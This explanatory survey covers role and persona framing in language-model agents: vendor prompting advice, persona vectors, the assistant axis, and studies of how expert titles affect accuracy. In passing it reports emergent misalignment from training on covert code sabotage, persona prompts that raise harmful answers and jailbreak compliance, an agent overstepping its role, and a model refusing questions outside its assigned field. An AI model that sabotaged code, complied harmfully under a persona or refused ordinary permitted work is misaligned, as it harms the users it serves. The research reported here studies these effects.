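# Role and Persona Framing in Language Model Agents, and Its Risks for Designers

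## What role framing is and what the model receives

Role framing means describing a language model, or a system built on one, as a person with a job, a character or a place in an organisation. It can be a single sentence, such as "You are an experienced tax adviser", or a simulated company in which one copy of a model manages several others. Developers use it because a job title is a quick way to write instructions and a team of named workers is easy to picture. At least one popular toolkit for building such systems now requires developers to enter a job title.

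### Models, prompts and agents

A language model takes in text and produces more text, a small chunk at a time. Its context is all the text it can read when it produces its next output. The context usually opens with a system prompt: standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's request. OpenAI, in its current guide for developers, calls these instructions developer messages and compares them to the definition of a function in a program, for which the user's message supplies the arguments. Where the two conflict, the developer's text takes priority. (OpenAI also sorts messages by "role", meaning developer, user or assistant. Those labels mark where a piece of text came from and have nothing to do with job titles.)

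The model does not keep its instructions between requests. OpenAI warns that its instructions setting applies to one request only, so a developer who continues a conversation has to send the text again. The model has the role of tax adviser only while the software keeps sending the sentence that assigns it.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with tools, until it finishes a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the prompts, processes the model's answers, tracks the state of the task and calls the tools, which are functions such as searching the web, editing a file or running a test. The model can only request a tool, by producing text in an agreed format. The harness then runs the function and adds the result to the context for the next model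 call.

### Three team members on one model

Suppose a company wants to let customers of its web shop download their past orders as a spreadsheet. A developer sets up three agents, a product manager, an engineer and a reviewer, all running on the same model. This is a homogeneous team, meaning that its members differ only in prompts, tools and position. The first call to the model might contain the following text.

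> You are a senior product manager at a small software company. You spent ten years in online retail and know what shoppers complain about. Your goal is to turn requests into clear specifications. Number each requirement, and list separately anything still undecided. Write the specification for this request: customers want to download their past orders as a spreadsheet.

The harness gives the model one tool for this call, a search through old customer messages. The model returns a specification, which the harness pastes into the next call.

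> You are a senior software engineer. You write clean, dependable code and take pride in it. Read the existing code first, and run the tests before you finish. Build what this specification describes: [the full text returned by the product manager's call].

The model now has tools to read files, change files and run tests. The engineer's part takes many calls, because each file or test result comes back as new text and triggers another call. Every call starts with the same opening lines. When the loop ends, the harness calls the model as reviewer, with a tool for reading files but none for changing them.

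> You are a meticulous code reviewer, known for catching what others miss. The last release broke the checkout page, and the company cannot go through another week like that. Your goal is to keep faulty code out of the product. Check the new code against each numbered requirement. Reply "approve", or list the faults and the lines where they occur.
>
> The specification: [the same text the engineer received]. The new code: [the changes the engineer's calls produced].

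Each team member consists of a prompt, a context and a set of permissions. Nothing in the reviewer's call indicates that the same model wrote the code. Any fresh perspective the reviewer brings comes from the harness, which kept the engineer's false starts and failed tests out of the reviewer's context. The reviewer doesn't change the files because it has no tool for doing so. If the developer had left that tool on, only the wording of the prompt would keep the reviewer from editing the code. The developer could even have run all three roles one after another in a single conversation.

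Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, define an agent as $a = (R, Y, P, S, T, f)$, where $R$ is the role context, $Y$ the objectives, $P$ the planning mechanisms, $S$ the stored knowledge, $T$ the tools, and $f$ the function that maps observations and stored state to actions. In these systems $f$ is the language model. The product manager, the engineer and the reviewer share one $f$, so any difference in how they work must come from the other five terms or from chance. The job title is a few words inside $R$, so many other things could explain why the reviewer catches a bug.

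### The parts of a role

People who talk of "giving the agent a role" may mean any of eight things. The spreadsheet team has all of them.

| Part | In the example | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Role label | "senior software engineer" | Text in the context |
| Goal | "keep faulty code out of the product" | Text in the context |
| Backstory | "ten years in online retail" | Text in the context |
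| Task story | The broken checkout page | Text in the context |
| Procedure | "Check the new code against each numbered requirement" | Text in the context |
| Tools | Reading files, changing files, running tests | Harness |
| Place in a hierarchy | The harness releases no code until the reviewer's call returns "approve" | Harness, sometimes text as well |
| Presentation to users | A name and a portrait beside the reviewer's comments | Screen |

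The label and the backstory are part of what developers call a persona, a description of who the model is to be. The task story describes the situation, including what has happened and what is at stake. Presentation, such as a portrait on a screen or a skeuomorphic interface that copies the look of an office, affects the people who use the system and can leave the model's context unchanged.

### From role-play to required fields

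Role framing took its present shape in 2023. That spring, the research system CAMEL had two copies of a chat model play complementary roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer, and work through a task by exchanging messages. Later that year, ChatDev and MetaGPT applied the idea by modelling their agents on a software company. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) describes ChatDev as a waterfall pipeline, in which agents with fixed engineering roles pass work from one phase to the next, and MetaGPT as a system that turns standard operating procedures into rules for how agents interact. Both are organisational metaphors, designs that borrow the structure of a human organisation, though ChatDev emphasises who does the work and MetaGPT emphasises how the work proceeds. Gas Town, a 2026 system for coding agents with a "Mayor" at its head, continues this approach.

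Frameworks then turned the research idea into fields that developers fill in. Orogat and colleagues class CrewAI and AutoGen, among others, as role-based frameworks, in which a written role shapes each agent's objectives, access to tools and interactions with other agents. They count about 38,000 stars for CrewAI on the code-sharing site GitHub and 50,000 for AutoGen. According to CrewAI's documentation page *Agents*, every agent must have a role, a goal and a backstory. Tools are optional and default to an empty list, and an agent can't delegate work unless the developer allows it. A developer can therefore describe an agent as a senior data scientist with ten years of experience without giving it a tool for opening a dataset.

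CrewAI inserts the developer's entries for these fields into a text template. One default template begins "You are {role}. {backstory} Your personal goal is: {goal}", according to the forum post *Agents ignore custom_system_template and custom_prompt_template*, written by a developer who had tried unsuccessfully to replace the defaults.

CrewAI also adds its own lines to the prompt. CrewAI's *Customizing Prompts* lists them under a warning about a "Production Transparency Issue", and the line for agents without tools reads "I MUST use these formats, my job depends on it!" The model therefore receives a fictional threat of dismissal that the developer never wrote. CrewAI advises developers to inspect the assembled prompt before they put a system into use, and supplies a short script that prints it.

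Developers cannot always see everything the model receives. Orogat and colleagues built the same trip-planning team in two frameworks, using the same small OpenAI model. In LangGraph, where the developer sets out the order of work as a graph, the job took four model calls and 138 input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In CrewAI, where the planner handed work to the other roles, it took seven calls and 2,677 tokens. Some of the difference came from an extra call after each tool result. The researchers could not retrieve CrewAI's internal delegation prompts, which were part of what the model received.

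### What the vendors now advise

CrewAI's *Crafting Effective Agents* recommends giving agents detailed professional identities and even levels of expertise, with novice agents for first drafts and "world-class" agents for critical tasks. The same model could be used at every level. The guide claims that specialised roles perform significantly better than general ones but offers no measurements. Yet it also tells developers to put 80% of their effort into designing tasks and 20% into defining agents, on the grounds that most failures start in the task.

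Its worked examples make the parts hard to tell apart. A plain "Researcher", good at finding information online, becomes an academic research specialist with a background in computer science and library science, who cross-references information and traces claims to primary sources. If the longer version does better, the reason may be the procedure of tracing claims, which a developer could ask for without any biography.

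Anthropic has lowered its claims for role prompting over time. An older, undated guide called it "the most powerful way to use system prompts with Claude" and promised better accuracy in work such as legal analysis. By November 2025, *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025) listed it among techniques that newer models need less and called heavy-handed role prompting "often unnecessary". It suggested naming the desired perspective instead, for example by requesting a portfolio analysis that focuses on risk tolerance rather than telling the model to be a financial adviser. The current guide, *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, still recommends a role and says that even one sentence makes a difference, but it now promises focus in behaviour and tone, not better accuracy.

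OpenAI's advice is less consistent. The template in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* opens with one or two sentences on the model's function, context and job, and the guide adds that personality text should not replace clear goals, success criteria or rules for tools. For coding with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tells developers to frame the model as a software engineering agent with well-defined responsibilities. The guide containing that advice still includes a sample prompt for GPT-5 that opens by calling the model a "world class web developer". The prompting advice in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* covers initiative, instruction following, writing style, delegation and testing, and has no section on assigning a role.

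Both companies also compare their models to employees when advising developers. Anthropic asks developers to think of Claude as a brilliant new employee who lacks context, and OpenAI likens its reasoning models to a senior co-worker and its GPT models to a junior one. These comparisons are role framing too, but they are aimed at the person who writes the prompt and need not reach the model.

### Three questions and a baseline

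Someone who adds a role and likes the result can ask whether the output changed, whether it improved, and whether it changed in the way the role's name suggests. The answers can differ. In the spreadsheet team's case, the words "meticulous code reviewer" might make the reports longer and sterner without increasing the number of real faults they contain, so the output changes but doesn't improve. The words might instead lead the model to flag every doubtful line, catching more faults but also raising more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much trouble the false alarms cause. Or the reviewer might do better than before, but do just as well under the title "gardener", in which case the improvement is real but the name didn't cause it.

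Answering all three questions requires a no-role baseline, in which the same model gets the same task without the role text. For the reviewer, that means deleting the sentence about the meticulous reviewer and keeping the instruction to check each numbered requirement. A developer who deletes the whole opening paragraph also removes the procedure and the task story, and then can't tell which part mattered.

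Anthropic's older guide includes a misleading comparison, because its two prompts differ in more than the role. The guide prints two answers about a software licensing agreement. One prompt asks for the risks, with a focus on indemnification, liability and ownership. The other tells the model it is General Counsel of a Fortune 500 company, adds that the agreement concerns core data infrastructure, and asks for a professional opinion. The General Counsel's answer is longer and far more alarmed in tone. Both answers report that damages are capped at $500, but only the General Counsel's answer describes this as a danger.

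The output changed, but we cannot tell whether the title caused the change, because the prompt also gained higher stakes and a request for an opinion. It is also unclear whether the answer improved. Without the role, the model reports that the company keeps ownership of its modifications, but with the role, it reports that the vendor gains joint ownership. The guide has a placeholder where the contract should be, so readers cannot check which answer is right.

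OpenAI cautions that a model's output varies from run to run, and that two versions of a model in the same family can respond differently to a prompt. One pair of answers is therefore weak evidence, so the prompts with and without the role both have to run many times on the same model version. Testing whether the role's name matters requires a third condition, an unrelated role of similar length, because any added sentence might shift the output a little. CrewAI makes the role fields compulsory, so a run without a role needs a custom template that omits them, and the tester has to check the printed prompt to confirm they are gone.

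## How a role description changes what a model computes

Comparison with a no-role baseline can show that the words "You are a meticulous code reviewer" changed a model's output. Explaining how they changed it starts with how a language model produces text.

### Role text and the next token

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens in its context. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, where $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens so far and $w_{n+1}$ is the next one. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

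An agent's context holds the role text $r$, the task $t$ and the history $h$ of earlier messages and tool results. The probability of a complete output $y$, made up of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_m$, is therefore

$$p(y \mid r, t, h) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid r, t, h, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

The role text appears in every factor, so it can affect every token. Removing it leaves $p(y \mid t, h)$, the no-role baseline. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the same in both cases.

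Suppose the reviewer in the spreadsheet team opens its reply with "approve" in 70% of runs without the sentence about being meticulous, and in 50% with it (the figures are invented). When the reply opens with a fault instead, that fault becomes part of the context and makes the model more likely to list more faults, since text that begins a list of faults usually continues it. A modest shift in the probabilities for the first token can therefore lead to a very different report, and no step in this process checks whether the faults are real.

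Role text can give a model facts about the project that it could not otherwise have, such as "The last release broke the checkout page." A title such as "senior software engineer" may make the model more likely to use something it learned in training, but it contains no facts about the code and can't supply what training left out. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. When asked for the current champions, the model may name France, even if it is playing a knowledgeable character.

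A role title could still improve a model's output without adding knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a model that has completed only its first phase of training can write high-quality code but often doesn't, because high-quality code isn't always the most probable continuation. Words that make good code more probable would therefore improve the output. But developers already train their finished models to write good code, so adding a title may make little difference. The next section covers experiments on accuracy that test this.

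### The role-play account

Models learn from text that includes novels, screenplays, interviews and biographies. When the context opens with a description of a character, the most plausible continuation is something that character might say. Shanahan and colleagues call this role-play, a term that lets people describe what the character wants or believes without attributing wants or beliefs to the network that generates the text.

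"Role Play with Large Language Models" compares the model to an improviser, since it has no script and doesn't settle on one character at the start. Many characters fit the opening text, and each new sentence rules some of them out. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. When a person asks a model to think of an object and then questions it, the answers are consistent with one another. But if the person regenerates the final answer, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers, because it never chose one. Similarly, "senior software engineer" doesn't select a particular engineer, so two runs of the prompt may produce a cautious one and a hasty one.

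The conversation also continues to shape the character, and can override the developer's description. After an agent has written fifty messages, the model has all of them as evidence of who is speaking, along with the developer's one-line description.

### What the two phases of training contribute

During pretraining, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a large collection of text. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to track what each of them wants and knows. After training on enough such text, the model can continue the words of many kinds of people, including engineers and reviewers, and of fictional robots.

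Post-training then uses mostly dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to make helpful, accurate replies more probable. According to the persona selection model, a working theory from Marks and colleagues, this phase selects and refines one of the characters the model can already portray. A developer's role description therefore applies to a model that already has a strong default character.

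Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly more broadly. Models trained to covertly add security holes to code have gone on to express a wish to harm people. This wider change doesn't appear when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The theory's explanation is that someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, whereas someone who writes flawed code on request is following instructions.

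In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers added material about a desired assistant character from the start of pretraining. When pretraining ended, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that could be due to chance. Most of the difference between the two models emerged only after post-training.

### Persona vectors

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They treat a consistent difference between two groups of points as a direction in that space.

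Chen and colleagues, in work with Anthropic in 2025, used this idea to find persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to character traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the method in full. To find the vector for "evil", the researcher prompts a model to be evil in one set of runs and harmless in another. A second model acts as judge and discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. The researcher then averages the activations over the remaining answers and subtracts:

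$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-},$$

where $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the mean activation with the trait and $\bar{h}^{-}$ the mean with its opposite. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model writes, a technique known as steering, makes the trait stronger. Subtracting it makes the trait weaker. Chen and colleagues found that system prompts, examples in the context and further training all move a model along the same vectors, as Marks and colleagues report.

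Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for four such vectors (evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour) in 17 snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish versions from partway through training. The first usable vectors appeared within 0.22% of pretraining, though humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Post-training reduced evil and sycophancy, mostly at the stage where the model learns from people's preferences between answers, but it did not remove the directions, and vectors from early snapshots still steered the finished chat model.

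Work on larger models also points to pretraining as the source. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered single features in four open models. Steering made models that had behaved well give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and it returned misaligned models to near-normal behaviour.

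### The assistant axis and ordinary job titles

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to whole characters, which are closer to a role like "senior software engineer" than traits such as evil are. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B played 275 roles, from reviewer to leviathan, with 1,200 answers for each role. A judge model removed answers that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for the rest.

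In all three models, the main line of variation ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional roles, such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant lay close to the professional end, at a distance of about 3% of the range. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the default Assistant's mean activation minus the mean activation across the roles the model fully played. Similar roles sit at the Assistant end of this axis even before post-training. When the researchers steered pretrained-only models toward that end, the models increasingly described themselves in roles such as therapist and consultant.

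The roles that developers favour are close to the model's default Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues tested 50 roles close to that persona, including researcher, debugger and lawyer, and found that the models usually took on the work but still identified themselves as an AI. When Qwen was prompted as a debugger and asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. It introduced itself as a software developer named Alex Carter only when the researchers steered it away from the Assistant persona.

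*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) found the same persistence in a small model, Gemma-3-4B, through a finer-grained analysis. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into components, many of which match recognisable concepts. The model was told that it was a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. Components behind typical Assistant habits, such as offering help, were active in 57% of these samples on average, compared with 82% when the model had no role. In stories about characters, they were active in at most 2.2% of samples. The component for validating the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every persona.

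A model's position on the axis affects how often it gives harmful answers. In tests by Lu and colleagues, models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time when the prompt assigned a character likely to cooperate with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same kinds of question were asked plainly. When the researchers kept activations from falling below a typical value along the axis, harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability.

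The default character can also slip without any such prompt. Over conversations of up to 15 turns, Lu and colleagues saw large shifts in therapy-like talk and in philosophical discussion of AI, but little in coding. But coding agents run for much longer. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed long agentic coding sessions with 23 models from 10 organisations and found substantial drift in some of them, mainly in how the model identified itself and in its tone. Compacting the context didn't reliably undo the drift, but a single reminder largely restored the intended manner. The study measured behaviour, so it can't show whether the models had moved along the axis.

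### Activations under a job prompt

*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, more than 90% of which contained role or identity instructions. The paper studies how such instructions affect the internal activations of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers tested six occupational roles, including a mergers lawyer, a professor of corporate law and a cashier. Every role answered the same 90 questions, 15 from each role's field. For each question, the researchers subtracted the activation under the default prompt from the activation under the role prompt, so that the subject matter would largely cancel out.

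The resulting vectors were stable across 30 repetitions, with every vector closest to the average for its own role. Even the vectors for the lawyer and the law professor, who share a field, were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama. The six roles also had much in common, with between 36% and 84% of each vector's squared length lying along a direction they all shared.

Steering with these vectors worked far better in Qwen than in Llama. A judge model rated 9.3% of Qwen's answers without a role prompt as coherent and fully in role. Adding the vector raised this to 32.0%, while a random vector of the same size had no reliable effect. An ordinary role prompt did about as well as the vector overall and much better on questions from the role's own field (80.0% against the vector's 55.6%). In Llama, the vector added at most 7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues had steered the same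 Llama model by contrasting a trait with its opposite, so the weak result may come from the experiment's set-up. Still, a role can be clearly detectable in a model's activations without giving researchers much control over the model's behaviour.

In *As X, Do Y*, Xu (2026) examined how a role combines with a task in small Gemma and Qwen models. Each prompt had four versions, with the role only, the task only, both, or neither. If $h$ is the activation and $B$ is a neutral filler, the role's effect is $\Delta_X = h_{XB} - h_{BB}$ and the task's effect is $\Delta_Y = h_{BY} - h_{BB}$. In the earlier layers, around the point where the answer begins, the combined effect $h_{XY} - h_{BB}$ is close to $\Delta_X + \Delta_Y$. When Xu replaced the real activations there with ones computed from that sum, the probabilities of the model's next ten tokens hardly changed.

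But the role's influence isn't stored at that one point. When Xu deleted the role text and inserted the saved activations in its place, the gap between the model's output and its output with the role text fell only from 3.05 to 2.84, where zero means identical predictions. Xu concludes that the model keeps drawing on the role's words through attention, which lets each new token take in information from earlier ones.

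There is less evidence from agents carrying out tasks. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) studied the "CEO" agent in ChatDev, a simulated software company from 2023. In small Qwen and Llama models, activations formed one pattern when the agent kept to its role and another when it overstepped. The text the agent had written would also differ between the two cases, which could explain some of the separation. The agent had a role prompt in both cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the role description.

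### A part or an internal state

On one account, the model plays a part, and the role describes the text it produces. On another, a character corresponds to something measurable inside the model that affects what it does. The two are compatible, at least in Shanahan and colleagues' version of the role-play account, because they expressly decline to say whether characters exist inside the network. Steering experiments have since supported the second account by showing that adding a particular direction changes behaviour predictably. In Qwen, adding a random direction doesn't have this effect. How deep the change goes is still disputed.

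Prompting a model to play a role seems to change its computation only shallowly. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a simple classifier to separate true from false statements using a model's activations. They then prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. The model answered every question about its identity in character. Yet false claims that the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, still registered as false, though slightly less strongly than matched claims the figure would have rejected.

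Further training on 300 in-character answers moved these claims only 0.05 along a scale from false (0) to true (1). The model stood by them 14% of the time when asked "Are you sure?" Emergent misalignment moved false claims about historical evils by 0.28, and the model stood by false claims 56% of the time. A more intensive form of character training produced a shift of 0.12, and the model stood by false claims 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may detect plausibility, or something else close to truth, rather than truth itself.

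Long role-play may change a model's internal representations more than a single prompt does. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes feeding a model pre-written conversations, including one in which it ends up describing itself as a god. True answers about general facts still registered as true, but on questions specific to the conversation, true answers came to register as false and false ones as true. An agent with a one-line title and a short task looks more like the prompted Darwin, while one with a long history in character may be closer to this case.

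Marks and colleagues are unsure how much the Assistant character explains. In one of their experiments, a user flips a coin to decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it strongly disfavours, and the model continues the user's message. It gave the flip that selected its preferred task an 88% probability and the other 1%, whereas its pretrained version was close to even on average across such tests. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's words, so renaming the speaker may not remove those preferences. Marks and colleagues also warn that today's tools may be better at finding representations left over from pretraining than new ones from post-training, which would bias the evidence towards their theory.

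### Internal states and professional skill

A role prompt can change a model's internal state, and in some models that state changes the output. The claim that this state matches the skills or thought processes of the job goes much further, and none of these studies compared a model's activations with how lawyers or engineers work. The judge in the occupational study rated how well an answer expressed the role. That study's prompts also described the occupation's habits and ways of reasoning, so its vectors can't isolate the effect of a job title.

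Xu's test of role-specific content has a similar limit. It counted terms that Xu had chosen from the role description, such as "scalability" and "single point of failure" for the engineer. Across eight roles, at least one such term appeared in 16 of 24 answers with the role text and in 1 of 24 without it. The role text clearly changed the vocabulary, but an answer can use these terms without identifying the bug.

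Sampedro Mazon and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues built steering vectors from the activations produced by roles such as mathematics teacher. The vectors raised scores on arithmetic and common-sense questions, and outperformed the role prompt in most settings. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the vectors differed from those of other roles, so the gain may have come from something many roles share, such as a habit of explaining each step.

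The debugger that called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience had the same weights as when it had answered as Qwen.

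## Effects of expert titles on accuracy and open-ended work

If calling a model a "world-class physics expert" helped it use more of what it learned in training, its score on a physics exam should go up. Exams are a good first test because each question has one correct answer, so sounding more professional doesn't raise the score. Open-ended work is harder to mark, and expert titles seem to help more there, at least when language models do the marking, as they usually do.

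### Exam questions

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran the exam test on six models from OpenAI and Google, all now several generations old. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the relevant subject score 65% on it, and skilled people from other fields score 34% with free use of the web. They also used 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question and so makes lucky guesses less likely.

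Each model answered every question 25 times under each of 12 prompts. Eight prompts gave the model the role of a world-class expert in a field such as physics, law or history. Three gave it the role of someone with little knowledge: a layperson, a confused young child, or a toddler who believes the moon is made of cheese. The last prompt added no role.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert title reliably raised any model's accuracy, even when the title matched the subject of the question. On MMLU-Pro, expert titles produced no significant gains in five of the six models, and the researchers found nine significant drops in accuracy. In the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, five expert titles raised accuracy, and the engineering title added 8.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain, so Basil and colleagues suspect the effect is specific to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

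The low-knowledge roles had more effect. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler role lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. A role can therefore make a model's answers worse, but an expert title adds little because the model's usual answers are already meant to be correct.

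In one exception, the young child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on GPQA Diamond by 9.8 points ($p = 0.005$). But the researchers compared 11 roles with the baseline in six models, for a total of 66 comparisons on that test. If no role had any effect and the comparisons were independent, about 28% of such studies would still produce at least one result this extreme.

Every run, including the baseline, used the standard GPQA system prompt, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly". The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding an expert title to a prompt that already assigned a generic role, rather than to the question alone.

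### Refusals by the wrong expert

Gemini 2.5 Flash in particular often declined to answer when the prompt made it an expert in an unrelated field. It did so in an average of 10.56 of the 25 runs per question, typically on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

A refusal normally counts as a wrong answer because it contains nothing to compare with the key. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time when it answers. If it refuses in 10.56 of 25 runs, it gets about 11.6 of the other 14.44 right and scores 46%, even though its knowledge of chemistry hasn't changed. The effect is larger if a question counts as passed only when most of the runs are correct, because 13 of the roughly 14 answers would have to be right.

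In this case the role changed the output as its name suggests, since a historian might well decline a question on organic chemistry, but the change also made the model less useful. A developer who gives an agent a narrow title runs the same risk whenever a task falls outside that field.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, argue that the effect of a title depends on which phase of training a task relies on. On their account, role text interferes with retrieving the facts, arithmetic and coding knowledge that a model acquires in pretraining, but strengthens the tone, format and habit of refusing harmful requests that it acquires in post-training.

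One study tested six open models, most of them small, with 12 personas at three lengths, from bare labels such as "You are a mathematician" to descriptions of about 150 tokens. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the bare label and 66.3% with the long description.

MT-Bench tested written answers with 80 two-part requests in eight categories, and a larger model marked the answers out of 10. Long personas raised the marks by 0.65 for extracting data from text, 0.60 for science and technology, and 0.40 for reasoning. Marks fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. JailbreakBench is a set of prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A "safety monitor" persona raised the share of these attacks that the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. The safety tests contained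 only harmful requests, so they did not measure whether the persona also led the model to refuse harmless ones.

One mathematics problem was to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, Mistral-7B correctly counted one outcome in 36 with a total below 3 and answered 35/36. With the mathematician persona, it began by counting "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" with a total below 3 and answered incorrectly.

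The results for individual models fit the theory only loosely. With matched expert personas, Mistral-7B's average score fell from 8.74 to 7.16, and its scores fell in all eight categories, including writing and role-play, where the theory predicts a gain. Each category has only ten questions, so smaller changes may be noise. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 7.40 to 6.75, but the uncertainties on those scores were 0.58 and 1.0, respectively.

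Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy fell the most, from 68.4% to 46.3%. Social science questions accounted for most of the drop, with accuracy on them falling from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers had no social science expert persona and used their "helpful assistant" persona instead, so the largest fall in the comparison came from a prompt that named no expertise. The 12 personas lowered the model's MMLU accuracy to 49.1% on average. The persona also replaced Llama's default system prompt, and removing that prompt alone lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

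The scoring method may also matter. On MMLU, Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, instead of having the model write an answer. A score below chance suggests that the added text disturbed the choice of letter rather than removing the model's knowledge. This could help explain why Basil and colleagues found much smaller effects in larger models.

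Every persona, whatever its field, raised the reasoning, coding and science scores of two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. One of them, R1-Llama-8B, averaged 6.51 without a persona, 6.73 with the matched expert and 6.75 across all the personas. Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra context prompted more reasoning and that the expert's identity was largely irrelevant.

### Using a persona only where it helps

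Expert personas helped on some requests and hurt on others, so Hu and colleagues built PRISM, a system that decides whether to use a persona for each request. The base model first writes sample requests suited to each of the 12 personas and answers each request with and without the matching persona. It then compares the two answers twice, in opposite orders, and chooses the persona answer only if it prefers that answer both times.

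The researchers use the winning answers to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that reproduces the persona's style without the persona text. They also train a gate, a small classifier that predicts from a request whether the persona would win. In the paper's simplified form, the gate computes

$$R(x) = \sigma(W \cdot h(x)),$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's activation after its first layer, $W$ is a set of learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a value between 0 and 1. If $R(x)$ is at least 0.5, the adapter switches on. Otherwise the original model answers.

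For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate turned the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions and for 73% to 78% of requests in the safety tests. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and the overall score rose from 71.8 to 73.5, compared with 72.2 when using the matched expert persona every time. In the two reasoning models, the gate sent over 97% of requests to the original model.

### Earlier claims of large gains

Much of the early enthusiasm for roles came from results with older models. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT a role for each of 12 reasoning tests, and its scores rose on ten. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several names.

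Few of these prompts gave only a title. The prompt for the letter puzzle told the model it was an excellent teacher showing students how to make a word from the last letters of other words, so the role also described the task. In a puzzle about flipping coins, the prompt assigned the model the role of the coin. Kong and colleagues think accuracy improved because the role tended to make the model write out its steps. The instruction "Let's think step by step" had a similar effect, raising accuracy to 53.2% on the letter puzzle and to 98.8% on the coin puzzle, compared with 89.4% for the role on the coin puzzle. Newer models usually write out their steps without being told to, which may be why the gains from roles have faded.

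In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 invent a suitable expert for each request and then answer as that expert. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the expert's answer in 48.5% of 500 cases and the plain answer in 23%. The expert's answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, whereas a prompt that only told the model to imagine it was an expert in the field did not change the length of its answers. The invented biographies contained much of what a good answer needs. Asked to describe an atom, the model first wrote that the expert could explain protons, neutrons, electrons in shells and the strong and weak nuclear forces. The expert's answer then mentioned the electromagnetic force and the strong nuclear force, which the plain answer left out.

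*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) retested *ExpertPrompting*, among other methods. Accuracy on reasoning questions improved by 1% on average, which could easily be chance ($p = .21$). This isn't a strict replication, because the original result measured a judge's preferences. It does show that a judge can prefer answers given in an expert persona without the model becoming more accurate.

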